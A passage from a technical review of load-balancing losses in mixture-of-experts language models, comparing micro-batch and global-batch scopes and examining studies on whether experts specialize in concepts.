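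Packing several documents into one sequence helps only a little. In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) calculate that a sequence of 8,192 tokens holds about five documents from Dolma3, a public training corpus, so it could cover at most five domains.

### Two versions of the same loss

Let a global batch consist of $D$ micro-batches of equal size. Expert $i$ has load $f_i^{(j)}$ and average router probability $P_i^{(j)}$ in micro-batch $j$, with loads again scaled to add up to one. Without the balancing weight, the micro-batch loss is

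$$L_{\text{micro}} = \frac{1}{D} \sum_{j=1}^{D} \Big( N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i^{(j)} P_i^{(j)} \Big)$$

The global-batch loss first averages the loads and probabilities over all micro-batches, giving $\bar f_i$ and $\bar P_i$:

$$L_{\text{global}} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar f_i \, \bar P_i = \frac{1}{D} \sum_{j=1}^{D} \Big( N \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar f_i \, P_i^{(j)} \Big)$$

In the example with code and fiction, suppose that the router gives one expert a probability of 1 for every token and that each micro-batch contains only one kind of text. Each micro-batch then has loads of 1 and 0, so its loss is 2, the maximum for two experts when loads and probabilities match. Over the global batch, both loads are one half, so the global-batch loss is 1, the value for perfectly equal use.

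Subtracting one formula from the other shows what the narrow scope adds:

$$L_{\text{micro}} - L_{\text{global}} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{Cov}_j\big( f_i^{(j)}, P_i^{(j)} \big)$$

The covariance is positive when an expert's load and its probability rise and fall together across micro-batches. The micro-batch loss therefore equals the global-batch loss plus a penalty on experts whose use varies between micro-batches. If the micro-batches come from different domains, the penalty falls directly on experts that are used more for some domains than for others.

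The extra term can be much larger than the penalty for unequal frequencies. In the earlier example of eight concepts with shares from 36.8% down to 4.6%, if each concept has its own expert and each micro-batch contains only one concept, the micro-batch loss is 8 and the global-batch loss is 1.65, compared with 1 for equal use. At a weight of 0.01, the added penalty for aligned experts is 0.07 with micro-batch balancing and 0.0065 with global-batch balancing. The narrower scope therefore accounts for about nine tenths of the micro-batch penalty, and unequal frequencies account for the rest.

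### Sharing the counts between devices

The second form of the global-batch loss is easy to compute across many devices. Each device counts how many of its tokens went to each expert and shares those $N$ counts. It then multiplies the resulting global loads by its own average probabilities. Training treats the loads as constants, so the devices don't need to exchange gradients for them or send the full record of which token chose which expert.

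With too few devices to process the whole global batch at once, each device works through several micro-batches before the model updates its parameters. Qiu and colleagues handle this with a buffer that adds up the counts as they arrive. At micro-batch $m$, the loss uses the loads so far:

$$\tilde f_i^{(m)} = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{m} C_i^{(j)}}{k \sum_{j=1}^{m} T_j}$$

Here $C_i^{(j)}$ is the number of tokens sent to expert $i$ in micro-batch $j$, summed over devices, and $T_j$ is the number of tokens in that micro-batch. The program empties the buffer after each parameter update.

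Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, explain why the buffer only approximates the global-batch loss. The loss for the first micro-batch uses only that micro-batch's counts, and the program doesn't correct its gradient when later counts arrive. An exact version would have to keep every micro-batch in memory until the last count comes in, run the routers twice, or use counts from an earlier step. Global-batch balancing is common, but their software, Olmo-core, offers the balancing loss only per sequence or per micro-batch on one device, and the wider scopes exist only as designs.

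### What a wider scope changed in language models

Qiu and colleagues, most of them from Alibaba's Qwen team, compared balancing scopes in models of three sizes. The smallest had 64 routed experts per layer, and the others had 160. All of them used 4 routed experts and 4 shared experts for each token, and none dropped tokens.

| Total (active) parameters | Training tokens | Scope in sequences | Perplexity | MMLU score |
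|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion (0.6 billion) | 120 billion | 4 → 512 | 8.167 → 8.038 | 41.6 → 43.5 |
| 3.4 billion (0.6 billion) | 400 billion | 2 → 512 | 7.383 → 7.198 | 48.8 → 49.8 |
| 15 billion (2.5 billion) | 400 billion | 16 → 512 | 5.778 → 5.603 | 60.0 → 60.8 |
| 43 billion (6.6 billion) | 120 billion | 8 → 128, with buffer | 5.862 → 5.779 | 55.0 → 57.3 |

In the smallest model, perplexity fell steadily as the scope grew from 2 sequences to 512, though most of the gain came before 128. According to the Qwen team's summary, mainstream frameworks reached a scope of only 8 to 16 sequences for larger models. Widening the scope added little overhead, and going from 2 sequences to 8 helped more than keeping the narrow scope and running six experts per token instead of four. At a scope of 128, adding the buffer lowered perplexity from 7.214 to 7.199, almost exactly the result at 512.

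Qiu and colleagues then counted how often text from each domain used each expert. With micro-batch balancing, English literature used nearly all experts equally. Code and mathematics used some experts slightly more than others, but no expert's selection frequency exceeded 0.15. With global-batch balancing, many experts exceeded 0.2 on mathematics. Chinese law, literature and instructions shared many of their most-used experts, which hardly overlapped with those for code. Fewer experts had high selection frequencies on general English text.

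These domain preferences don't show what else the experts receive. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly analyzed selection frequencies and did not validate specialization more rigorously.

### Variety, not the number of tokens

A wider scope covers more tokens and more kinds of text, and the additional tokens alone might help by making the load estimate less noisy. Qiu and colleagues separated the two factors with a shuffled version of the micro-batch loss. They collected the expert choices from all devices, drew a random sample of tokens the size of one micro-batch, and computed the loads from that sample, which had the same mix of text as the global batch.

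| Training tokens | Micro-batch perplexity | Shuffled perplexity | Global-batch perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 billion | 8.167 | 8.041 | 8.038 |
| 400 billion | 7.383 | 7.214 | 7.198 |

The shuffled version achieved 98% of the improvement in the shorter run and 91% in the longer one, as one would expect from sampling theory. In the shorter run, a micro-batch had 16,384 tokens, in 4 sequences of 4,096. If loads are even, an expert receives about 1,024 of them, and chance alone changes that number by only about 3%. A random sample of this size estimates the load over the corpus accurately enough, whereas 16,384 tokens of code give a badly biased estimate.

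Lowering the weight of the micro-batch loss improved perplexity much less than balancing over the global batch. When Qiu and colleagues lowered the weight from 0.008 to 0.004 and then to 0.001, perplexity went from 8.167 to 8.154 and then 8.159. Global-batch balancing at the original weight reached 8.038. A lower weight reduces the penalty on domain preference, but it reduces the protection against neglected experts by the same factor. Global-batch balancing removes that penalty while still protecting against neglected experts.

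The scope also matters most early in training. The following runs of the smallest model lasted 100,000 steps, and some changed scope partway through.

| Scope in sequences | Step of the change | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 throughout | – | 7.383 |
| 2, then 512 | 50,000 | 7.322 |
| 2, then 512 | 30,000 | 7.297 |
| 2, then 512 | 10,000 | 7.283 |
| 512 throughout | – | 7.199 |
| 512, then 2 | 50,000 | 7.373 |

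Even a model that switched to the wide scope after a tenth of its training kept almost half of its disadvantage. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to routing choices settling early. Developers therefore can't easily give a finished model experts with clearer domains by changing the loss. The last row shows that half a run with the narrow scope undid nearly all of the benefit.

### The price in speed

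Loads that are equal over the global batch can still be very unequal at any moment, so some processors wait for others. In the 43-billion-parameter model, a training step took 1.64 seconds with global-batch balancing and 1.55 seconds with micro-batch balancing, a slowdown of 5.8%. Communication accounted for about one percentage point and local imbalance for most of the rest. Qiu and colleagues then added a micro-batch loss with 1% of the weight of the global one. This cut the step to 1.59 seconds and raised perplexity only from 5.779 to 5.795. DeepSeek-V3 makes a similar compromise by using a sequence-level loss with a small weight.

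Released models also show local imbalance. *TopoEP* (2026) measured expert loads in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which belongs to a family trained with global-batch balancing. On mathematics problems and on code, a few experts in most layers received several times the uniform load. Between one micro-batch and the next, 16% of the eight busiest experts changed on mathematics and 20% on code.

*Seeing but Not Thinking* (Xu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a related model that also accepts images. Experts selected more often on school mathematics problems than on general instructions, by at least 0.3 in selection frequency, were mostly in the middle layers. The researchers attribute the lack of domain specialization in early models such as OpenMoE to the design of the balancing loss, and regard specialization as normal in modern models. The older and newer models differ in much besides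 the scope of balancing, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled runs of Qiu and colleagues.

### Comparing methods at equal scope

The 2024 experiments with router biases balanced load over a different scope for each method. DeepSeek-AI later ran the missing comparison by computing the balancing loss over the whole batch. In a one-billion-parameter model, validation loss was 2.258 with the sequence-level loss, 2.253 with the bias, and 2.253 with the batch-level loss. In a three-billion-parameter model, the figures were 2.085, 2.080, and 2.080, respectively. A difference of 0.005 in loss is about 0.5% in perplexity, close to the bias's 0.6% advantage in the 2024 experiments. Most of that advantage may therefore have come from the difference in scope.

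Qiu and colleagues varied the scope of both methods in their smallest model:

| Scope in sequences | Perplexity with balancing loss | Perplexity with router bias |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.167 | 8.521 |
| 512 | 8.038 | 8.080 |

A narrow balancing scope hurt the models with the bias more than the others, and at the wide scope the two methods performed similarly. The models with the bias also used sigmoid scores while the others used a softmax, so the small remaining difference is weak evidence about which method is better.

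### A testbed with a reference router

Qiu and colleagues could not tell how far their experts were from an ideal division of the text, because natural training data has no agreed list of domains. Falke and colleagues, at Amazon, built a test with known domains by using languages as the domains. Their training data consists of equal amounts of Wikipedia articles in eight languages: German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic. They chose languages with different scripts so that even a single token would usually be enough to identify its language.

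The standard model is tiny, with one layer, 50 million active parameters and 270 million in total. It runs 4 of 32 experts per token, so each language can have its own group of four experts. Each run lasted 20,000 steps, or about 10.5 billion tokens.

For comparison, Falke and colleagues built a reference router that assigns tokens by language. Digits, punctuation and many names occur in all eight languages, and forcing them into one group harmed the model. The researchers therefore trained a small classifier to guess a token's language without its context. The router sends to their language's four experts the half of the tokens with the most confident correct guesses, and the model learns where to send the rest. A model with this router had a lower validation loss than any model that learned all of its routing.

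They measured two properties of the learned routers. Routing purity is the share of an expert's tokens that come from its most common language, averaged over experts:

$$\text{Purity} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\max_d f_i^d}{f_i}$$

where $f_i^d$ is the part of expert $i$'s load that comes from language $d$. They count only language-specific tokens here. An expert that receives all eight languages equally scores 0.125, and an expert with one language scores 1. Purity corresponds to the first condition for concept alignment, that an expert's tokens share one concept. It doesn't test the second, that the expert receives most of the concept's tokens.

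Expert utilization measures evenness:

$$\text{Utilization} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \min\!\Big( f_i, \frac{1}{N} \Big)$$

The score counts each expert's load only up to an equal share, so it is 1 only when all loads are equal. With four experts, an equal share is 0.25, so loads of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give a score of $0.25 + 0.3 = 0.55$. Falke and colleagues always compute both measures over the global batch, whatever scope the balancing method uses.

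### What 98 configurations had in common

Falke and colleagues tried 98 combinations of method, scope and strength. The methods were the balancing loss, router biases, Sinkhorn's algorithm and the forced equal assignment of BASE. The scope ranged from one sequence to all 64 in the global batch. For the balancing loss, they varied the weight from 1 down to about 0.00003.

When the balancing loss was computed over single sequences, reducing its weight raised purity and lowered utilization, in an almost linear tradeoff. Wider scopes allowed combinations of the two that no weight could achieve on single sequences. Models with higher combined scores for utilization and purity also tended to have lower validation loss, with a rank correlation of −0.80.

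The choice of method mattered much less than the scope. Forced assignment necessarily had the highest utilization, but all four methods did well when the scope was large enough. These results agree with those of Qiu and colleagues and DeepSeek-AI, although Falke and colleagues tested router biases only over the global batch.

A capacity limit makes experts drop excess tokens in each local batch, so a batch of Korean text overflows the Korean experts even if their load is perfectly even across the global batch. Tighter limits lowered the highest purity any model reached. They also shifted the lowest validation loss from models with high purity and high utilization to models balanced strongly at a narrow scope, because only the latter avoided dropping many tokens. The harm from dropped tokens outweighed the benefit of specialization. A developer who widens the scope but keeps a strict capacity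 limit can therefore end up with a worse model.

Two further tests complicate the aim of using all experts equally. When Falke and colleagues split the experts into smaller ones and ran proportionally more of them, the models with the lowest loss had lower utilization. High utilization seems to matter less when experts are small. They also trained an eight-layer model with experts in four of the layers. Purity was low in the first of these four layers and very high in the last, whatever the method, which suggests that one balancing strength may not suit all layers.

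To test the effect of scope at a realistic scale, Falke and colleagues trained models with 9.6 billion parameters, 0.8 billion of them active, on two trillion tokens of Dolma3. The balancing loss had a weight of 0.002 and a scope of 4, 16 or 64 sequences. Utilization was about 0.96 in every run, but validation loss improved clearly as the scope widened. Scientific papers and mathematics gained more than ordinary web text. Dolma3 has no reference router, so they could not measure purity. They infer better specialization from the pattern of gains, which is plausible but indirect evidence.

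### Why the domains had equal sizes

Falke and colleagues made the eight languages equally common so that "balancing objectives do not conflict with expert specialization". This was a sensible choice for comparing scopes, but it removed the conflict between equal load and unequal concept frequencies.

Each language makes up 12.5% of the data, and under equal load each expert receives 4/32 of the tokens, which is also 12.5%. A language fills each of its four experts exactly. The two shares stay close in the additional tests with mismatched numbers. With seven languages, each makes up 14.3% of the data. With 40 experts and four active, the equal load is 10% and each language still makes up 12.5%. In every case a language has enough tokens to fill an expert, but not so many that equal load must split it.

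The earlier example with eight concepts and eight experts shows what values the same two measures would take for unequal domains. If each expert holds one whole concept, purity is 1 but utilization is only 0.70, because the experts for rare concepts receive far less than an equal share of the load. The arrangement with equal loads has a utilization of 1 and an average purity of 0.84, but the average doesn't show that neither of the rare concepts, 7 and 8, is the main concept of any expert. The two measures cannot both reach 1 on this data, however wide the scope of balancing.

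The 9.6-billion-parameter models used naturally unequal data, and the wider scope still helped. But with utilization near 0.96, their experts can't have followed concept frequencies as unequal as those in the example. Falke and colleagues also trained their 98 small configurations on Dolma3, where validation loss had a rank correlation of only −0.28 with the purity and utilization measured on the eight languages. They attribute the weak correlation to noise and natural imbalance in the data, which small models can't overcome. It might also mean that a router suited to equal domains is not the best one for unequal domains, and their experiment can't separate these explanations.

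### Balancing over the whole distribution

One can extend the scope beyond the global batch. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *$\phi$-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training*, aim for equal use over the entire distribution of training data. They apply a convex function $\phi$, such as the sum of squares, to the average routing probabilities $\bar p$ over all data. Applying it to each small batch instead gives a result that is too high on average:

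$$\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\hat p)\big] \ge \phi(\bar p)$$

where $\hat p$ is the average in one batch. For half the sum of squares, the difference is half the summed variance of the experts' probabilities across batches. This is the same kind of extra penalty that separates the micro-batch loss from the global one.

Their solution keeps a running average $m$ of past batches and uses it to set a price for each expert:

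$$m \leftarrow (1-\eta)\, m + \eta\, \hat p, \qquad L = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat p_i \, \frac{\partial \phi}{\partial m_i}$$

The method applies a larger penalty to an expert that has been heavily used over many batches, while a burst of code in one batch hardly changes the penalty. In pretraining experiments, it gave more even loads than the standard loss, with similar or better validation loss. The method also replaces token counts with probabilities, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tracking load over more batches.

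Chen and colleagues require $\phi$ to be strictly convex and to treat all experts alike, so it is minimized only when all experts are used equally. An expert for a concept that accounts for 0.1% of the tokens is as far from this target over a trillion tokens as over a million. Balancing over more tokens allows an expert to be idle for a while, but it must still process an equal share of the tokens over the whole corpus.

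Whether experts are used equally also depends on the data the model is seeing. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports that an abrupt change of data mix made the balancing loss spike, while a gradual change largely avoided this. Loads became more even after the abrupt change, but some previously busy experts fell in the ranking by load and others rose. If an expert held one whole concept and that concept became twice as common, the balancing method would push part of it back out of the expert.

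A wider scope also doesn't make the loss a reliable measure of balance. The loss can fall below 1 while loads are uneven, as an earlier example showed, and Tao and colleagues show that this can happen at any scope. They observed the problem in a model with 64 experts per layer and a sequence-level loss with a high weight of 0.05. The loss fell by 12% while the worst ratio of the busiest expert's load to the average load rose from 2.7 to 6.3 and the model's predictions got worse. A copy that continued from a checkpoint with a weight of 0.005 did not have this problem. Tao and colleagues tested only one model, and at a narrow scope.

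Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, address a milder case, in which a few experts receive almost nothing although the global-batch loss looks balanced. Their system, in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program, produced an additional penalty for any expert whose load is below $0.064/N$, or 6.4% of an equal share. In larger models, the new loss gave consistently better results than the global-batch loss alone. Such a low minimum would by itself leave a lot of room for unequal concepts, but Lange and colleagues add the penalty to the ordinary loss, which still favors equal use.

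### Tests with unequal languages

In *Overcoming Data Imbalances with Expert Selection Biases*, Tarun, Meister and Bosselut (2026) trained models on tokens that were 86.4% English, 10% Korean, 2.7% Urdu and 0.85% Swahili. All models had a balancing loss with a weight of 0.001. For some models, they also assigned each language a set of preferred experts and added a small bonus to those experts' selection scores during training. Unlike a load-balancing bias, this bonus depends on the token's language. Swahili's share of the experts was about four times its share of the data.

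The table gives the change in validation loss that the bonus produced, measured after removing it from the trained model.

| Language | Share of tokens | 345 million parameters | 3 billion | 10.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86.4% | +0.05% | −0.01% | +0.02% |
| Korean | 10% | −0.01% | −0.11% | 0.00% |
| Urdu | 2.7% | −0.23% | −0.31% | −0.10% |
| Swahili | 0.85% | −0.55% | −0.40% | −0.30% |

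The gains are small but largest for the rarest language at every model size, and English loses almost nothing. Reducing the amount of English data did not produce the same gains, so rare languages seem to benefit from more expert capacity than ordinary training gives them.

Switching off experts showed more directly how the models handled Swahili. In a model with the bonus, disabling Swahili's four preferred experts raised its loss by 107%, but in the ordinary model, disabling the four experts Swahili used most raised it by only 9%. Swahili didn't depend on any small group of experts in the ordinary model, as one would expect if that model spread a rare language over experts that mainly serve other languages. Tarun and colleagues did not vary the scope or strength of the balancing loss, so the result doesn't show that balancing caused this.

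The preferred experts are not necessarily concept-aligned either. In a layer that runs 8 of 128 experts, an equal load is 6.25% of tokens per expert. Even an expert that received every Swahili token would need at least 86% of an equal load to come from other languages. The bonus can therefore make an expert essential to Swahili, but not exclusive to it when loads are equal.

Complete separation did not work reliably in these experiments. In a mixture of eight languages, Tarun and colleagues compared the bonus with fixed groups of experts for each language. The fixed groups lowered the loss on Khmer by 4.1% but raised it by 2.0% on Chinese and 1.0% on Swahili. Averaged over the seven languages other than English, fixed groups raised the loss by 0.05%, while the bonus lowered it by 0.29%. Falke and colleagues had found that a reference router based on language beat every learned router, but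 their languages were equally common and half of the tokens could go to any expert.

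## Whether trained experts mix unrelated concepts, and whether balancing is the cause

Tarun and colleagues could measure how their models handled Swahili because they knew which tokens were Swahili. Nobody has labeled all the concepts in ordinary text, so researchers studying a trained model must first work out what an expert's tokens have in common. Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to do this for OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b.

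The study's aim was to decide between two hypotheses about the categories that share an expert. Under the domain specialization hypothesis, the categories form a single domain, such as medical text. Under the superposed specialization hypothesis, the categories are largely unrelated.

### Predicting the router's choices from features

Lasy and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to extract the active features from each token's vector just before the layer processed it. For each expert, they then trained a linear classifier to predict from these features whether the router would choose that expert. For comparison, they made the same prediction from the token, and from other summaries of the vector with the same number of non-zero entries. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1. They combine precision (the share of predicted choices that were correct) and recall (the share of actual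 choices that the classifier predicted).

| Information used for the prediction | OLMoE, layer 11 | gpt-oss-20b, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| The token | 0.564 | 0.296 |
| The token and the one before it | 0.633 | 0.356 |
| Largest entries of the vector | 0.666 | 0.586 |
| Largest principal components | 0.680 | 0.536 |
| Autoencoder features | 0.740 | 0.730 |

In gpt-oss-20b, the word predicts routing poorly, while the features predict it fairly well. In layer 16, however, the features scored 0.439, below the 0.559 scored by the largest vector entries. The autoencoder for that layer was also the least accurate at reconstructing its input.

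The classifiers needed many features at once. In layer 12, they scored 0.185 using only each token's strongest feature, compared with 0.730 using up to 128 features. Lasy and colleagues take this as a sign that experts respond to several concepts. But a single broad domain would also involve many features, so how the features relate to each other matters more than how many there are.

### Eleven clusters per expert

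To answer it, they looked for the features that do most to get an expert chosen. They defined a routing margin

$$m_i(x) = s_i - \tau_i$$

where $s_i$ is the expert's score and $\tau_i$ is the $k$-th highest score among the other experts. The router chooses the expert when the margin is positive. The contribution of feature $f$ is approximately

$$c_{if}(x) = z_f \; d_f \cdot \nabla_x m_i(x)$$

where $z_f$ is the feature's strength and $d_f$ is its direction in the token's vector. This estimates how far the margin would fall without the feature. Lasy and colleagues averaged the positive contributions over tokens that went to the expert, subtracted the average over tokens that did not, and kept the 20 features with the highest results. They counted each feature for one expert only.

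A language model then described each feature from the texts that activated it most. Lasy and colleagues grouped the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning and counted how many clusters each expert's 20 features occupied. If all 20 belonged to one domain, the count would be 1. If they fell at random among 50 clusters of equal size, it would be

$$50\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

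The average was 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE and 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, the deepest layers tested. If an expert's features came at random from just 14 of the 50 clusters, the expected count would be 10.8, and with 15 clusters it would be 11.2. So a typical expert's features are somewhat restricted but still cover more than a quarter of the clusters.

The count does not show how far apart the clusters are. An expert for programming might have features about Python, web pages and error messages in three clusters, and these would count the same as three unrelated subjects. The chance level also depends on the sizes of the clusters. If their sizes were proportional to one over rank, the chance level would be about 12.5 instead of 16.6, and the observed values would look almost random.

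One randomly selected expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b responds to words for injuries such as "bruised" and "blister", to code and scientific notation, to the last parts of brand names, and to electronic components such as diodes and resistors. These topics are mostly unrelated, but many of the examples are pieces of words that the tokenizer has split, such as "bruis" and "rect" (from "rectifiers"). Completing split words might be part of what the expert does, and a list of topics would not show that.

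Lasy and colleagues also ran a coarser test on about ten million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile, including scientific, legal and code collections. For each expert, they divided a collection's share of the expert's tokens by its share of all tokens. In gpt-oss-20b, an expert that received the average 12.5% of all tokens, including every token from one collection, would score 8 for that collection. A few experts scored well above 1 for particular collections, such as GitHub or arXiv, but most scores were close to 1. This is evidence against experts for whole collections, but weaker evidence about domains that cut across collections, such as numbers or quoted speech.

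### How few clusters an expert could have

A count of 1 is a demanding standard for these two models, because each token goes to several experts. Suppose that every token belongs to exactly one of the 50 clusters. Then at least $k$ experts must handle each cluster, which makes at least $50k$ pairings of a cluster with an expert. Spread over $N$ experts, that is an average of

$$\frac{50k}{N} = \frac{50 \times 4}{32} = \frac{50 \times 8}{64} = 6.25$$

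clusters per expert, in gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE alike. This minimum holds whether or not the loads are equal. Twenty features drawn at random from about six clusters would occupy nearly all of them, so a count of about 6 is a more realistic comparison for perfectly tidy routing than a count of 1.

The minimum no longer holds if a token can belong to several clusters at once, since one expert might then respond to the token's language and another to its grammar. Real tokens do have many active features, so 6 is only a rough guide. Still, the gap to explain may be from 6 to 11 rather than from 1 to 11.

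### Two explanations for the mixing

Lasy and colleagues offer one explanation that doesn't involve balancing. They extend the argument about superposition from neurons to experts, reasoning that concepts that seldom occur together can share an expert's neurons with little interference. A model could then gain by putting C code and cooking herbs in the same expert and putting concepts that tend to occur together in different experts.

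This argument leaves out a benefit of grouping related concepts, which is that they often need similar processing, so an expert that holds both can use the same computation for each. If interference alone determined the grouping, related features would tend to be in different experts, and the cluster count should be at or above chance. It was below chance, at least if the clusters are of similar size, so something must also keep related features together.

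The other explanation is that balancing load over a narrow scope pushes the router to send tokens from each domain to every expert.

Lasy and colleagues make this argument about small training batches, but they also note that OLMoE used batches of four million tokens, enough for thousands of documents. The argument applies to such a model only if the software computed the loss over smaller parts of the batch, as common frameworks did. The batch size of gpt-oss-20b is not public.

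Lasy and colleagues did not vary balancing, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations. The similar counts in the two models can't either, because both models run an eighth of their experts for each token, and they differ in size, data and much else. Lasy and colleagues list the role of balancing losses among the open questions.

### Experts as narrow task specialists

Herbst and colleagues are much more optimistic. They say experts specialize in narrow tasks, and they consider a short label enough to describe what most experts do.

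They measured the size of the update that each expert contributes for each token, $g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x)\rVert$, across two million tokens of text cut into 32-token sequences. For each expert, they kept the 40 sequences where this size peaked highest. They gave a language model 20 of these sequences, along with the words that the expert made more likely at the peaks, and had it write a one-sentence label. They then gave another language model 10 of the remaining sequences, mixed with 10 from other experts in the same layer, and had it decide which ones fitted the label.

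Herbst and colleagues did this for all experts in eight layers of OLMoE and in three layers each of two larger models, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8, and those for Qwen3 often exceeded 0.9. The labels ranged from chemical suffixes in an early layer of OLMoE to patents and legal citations in a middle one. One expert in Qwen3 responded to the administrative geography of Iran.

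They also tested whether the labels predicted the behavior of 30 OLMoE experts on new sentences. For each expert, a language model used the label to write 20 sentences in which the expert should help predict a particular word. In most cases the router chose the expert, and the expert was among the eight largest contributors to that word in its layer. By chance the router would choose it only one time in eight, because OLMoE runs 8 of 64 experts. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time. This result is less informative, because an average expert is left out 87.5% of the time anyway.

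Herbst and colleagues conclude from a third measurement that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than broad domains. They divided the vocabulary into 10 to 5,000 clusters and calculated how much the mix of words an expert promotes differs from the layer's average. In the late layers of OLMoE, the difference was much greater with 5,000 clusters than with 10.

The conclusion is reasonable, but an expert with several unrelated narrow tasks would give the same result. If it promoted both preprocessor directives and the names of herbs, its mix of topics might look fairly ordinary across 10 broad topics but would look very unusual across 5,000 narrow ones. Merging clusters also cannot increase this kind of difference, so finer divisions tend to give higher scores for any expert.

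### Whether the two studies conflict

The studies examined different parts of what an expert does. Herbst and colleagues labeled and tested each expert on the 40 sequences, out of 62,500, in which it had the strongest effect. With an average load, an OLMoE expert processes about 250,000 of the two million tokens in the full set, so a label can accurately describe those 40 sequences without describing most of the tokens the expert processes.

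Lasy and colleagues compared labels on a more ordinary sample. Their method, RouterInterp, takes an expert's 45 most important features. For each feature, it collects passages where the feature is active and the router chose the expert, and passages where the feature is active but the router did not choose the expert. A language model turns these passages into a description, which may list several unrelated patterns. Another language model then uses the description to judge new passages, 15% of which contain tokens that went to the expert. On a sample of 150 passages, this judge agreed with human raters about as often as the raters agreed with each other.

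| Basis of the description | OLMoE | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens that most often go to the expert | 0.342 | 0.299 |
| Strongest effects (method of Herbst and colleagues) | 0.305 | 0.383 |
| Autoencoder features (RouterInterp) | 0.602 | 0.492 |

These F1 scores are not directly comparable with the scores above 0.8 that Herbst and colleagues reported, because their test had equal numbers of matching and other passages, while this one has a smaller share of matching passages. Answering "yes" every time would score 0.67 in a balanced test but only 0.26 here. A judge that is right about 80% of both kinds of passages would score 0.80 in a balanced test and about 0.55 here. The change in proportions therefore accounts for a good part of the drop to between 0.3 and 0.4. The rest must come from the wider sample of passages and the judge's stricter instructions.

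So the two sets of results are compatible. Many experts have a nameable specialty where their effect is strongest, but they also receive many kinds of other tokens. The studies disagree on whether the specialty is a good summary of the expert. It isn't a good summary for auditing a model, because an auditor who trusted the label would miss most of the expert's uses. RouterInterp's longer descriptions do better but lose some of the convenience of having only 32 experts to label. Going from 25 to 45 features added about 90 tokens to the average description and raised its score by only about 0.03.

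There is also disagreement about what counts as one concept. Herbst and colleagues examined five labels that failed, including one for an OLMoE expert that completes "i.e." after "i", completes "jungle" after "j", and adds the colon to "C:" in file paths. These completions share no topic, so a topic-based measure would count several concepts. By function, they look like the single task of finishing a string after its first letter or two. Lasy and colleagues raise the same possibility, that experts group tokens by the processing they need rather than by meaning, but they did not test it. If it is right, some of the mixing in their cluster counts is only apparent.

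### What the geometry of token vectors explains

In *The Myth of Expert Specialization*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick approach the question from the router, which can only sort tokens by how the model has already arranged their vectors. For two tokens with vectors $x_t$ and $x_u$, they prove that

$$\lVert W(x_t - x_u)\rVert \;\le\; \lVert W\Pi\rVert \, \lVert \Pi(x_t - x_u)\rVert + \lVert W(I-\Pi)(x_t - x_u)\rVert$$

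where $W$ is the router's matrix and $\Pi$ keeps only the directions that account for most of the variation in the data. The last term is then small, so tokens that are close together in those directions must receive similar scores. The inequality says nothing about tokens that are far apart. In five trained models, such pairs sometimes had similar scores and sometimes very different ones.

A router can therefore send unrelated groups of tokens to the same expert, with or without balancing. An expert also can't be easier to interpret than the vectors it receives.

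Expert use can also depend on things other than the subject. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick ran solutions to 30 contest mathematics problems, written by 60 language models, through three mixture-of-experts models. Solutions to the same problem written by different models shared only about 60% of their most-used experts, no more than solutions to different problems written by the same model.

A further result concerns balancing directly. Suppose that every token vector is the sum of a shared part and an individual part, $x_t = \mu + \xi_t$, and that the individual parts average out to zero. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick consider a simplified balancing loss, the squared distance between the average routing probabilities and equal ones:

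$$L = \Big\lVert \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{softmax}(W x_t) - \frac{1}{N}\mathbf{1} \Big\rVert^2$$

When scores are small, each probability is roughly $1/N$ plus $1/N$ times the difference between the expert's score and the average score. The individual parts cancel when averaged over tokens, which leaves

$$L \approx \frac{1}{N^2} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big( w_i \cdot \mu - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} w_j \cdot \mu \Big)^2$$

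This is zero only if $w_i \cdot \mu$ is the same for every expert. The part the tokens share then changes every expert's score by the same amount and doesn't affect which experts are chosen, so the loss trains the router to choose experts only by how the tokens differ.

If all the tokens in the balancing scope are code, the router can't use that shared feature to choose between experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest that this might explain why Qiu and colleagues found so little domain preference with micro-batch balancing. In a more varied batch, only some tokens are code, so the router can use that feature again.

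The proposition does not show that balancing prevents concept-aligned experts when concepts differ in frequency. For example, suppose two concepts with perpendicular directions $c_1$ and $c_2$ make up 80% and 20% of tokens, so that $\mu = 0.8\,c_1 + 0.2\,c_2$. If the router rows are $w_1 = 0.1\,c_1$ and $w_2 = 0.4\,c_2$, then $w_1 \cdot \mu$ and $w_2 \cdot \mu$ both equal 0.08, and the simplified loss is almost zero. Yet top-1 routing sends each concept to its own expert, with loads of 80% and 20%. The simplified loss depends only on average probabilities. The Switch loss also depends on the actual loads and would keep pushing tokens away from the busier expert.

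Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick looked for the predicted effect in released models. In gpt-oss-20b, which they list as trained with a balancing loss, the tokens' vectors become more alike in deeper layers. The router's scores do not become more alike to the same degree, because the router's rows overlap little with the direction the vectors share. The researchers found no such suppression in Trinity-Mini, which uses a router bias instead of a loss. DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Moonlight, which share an architecture, differ in a similar way.

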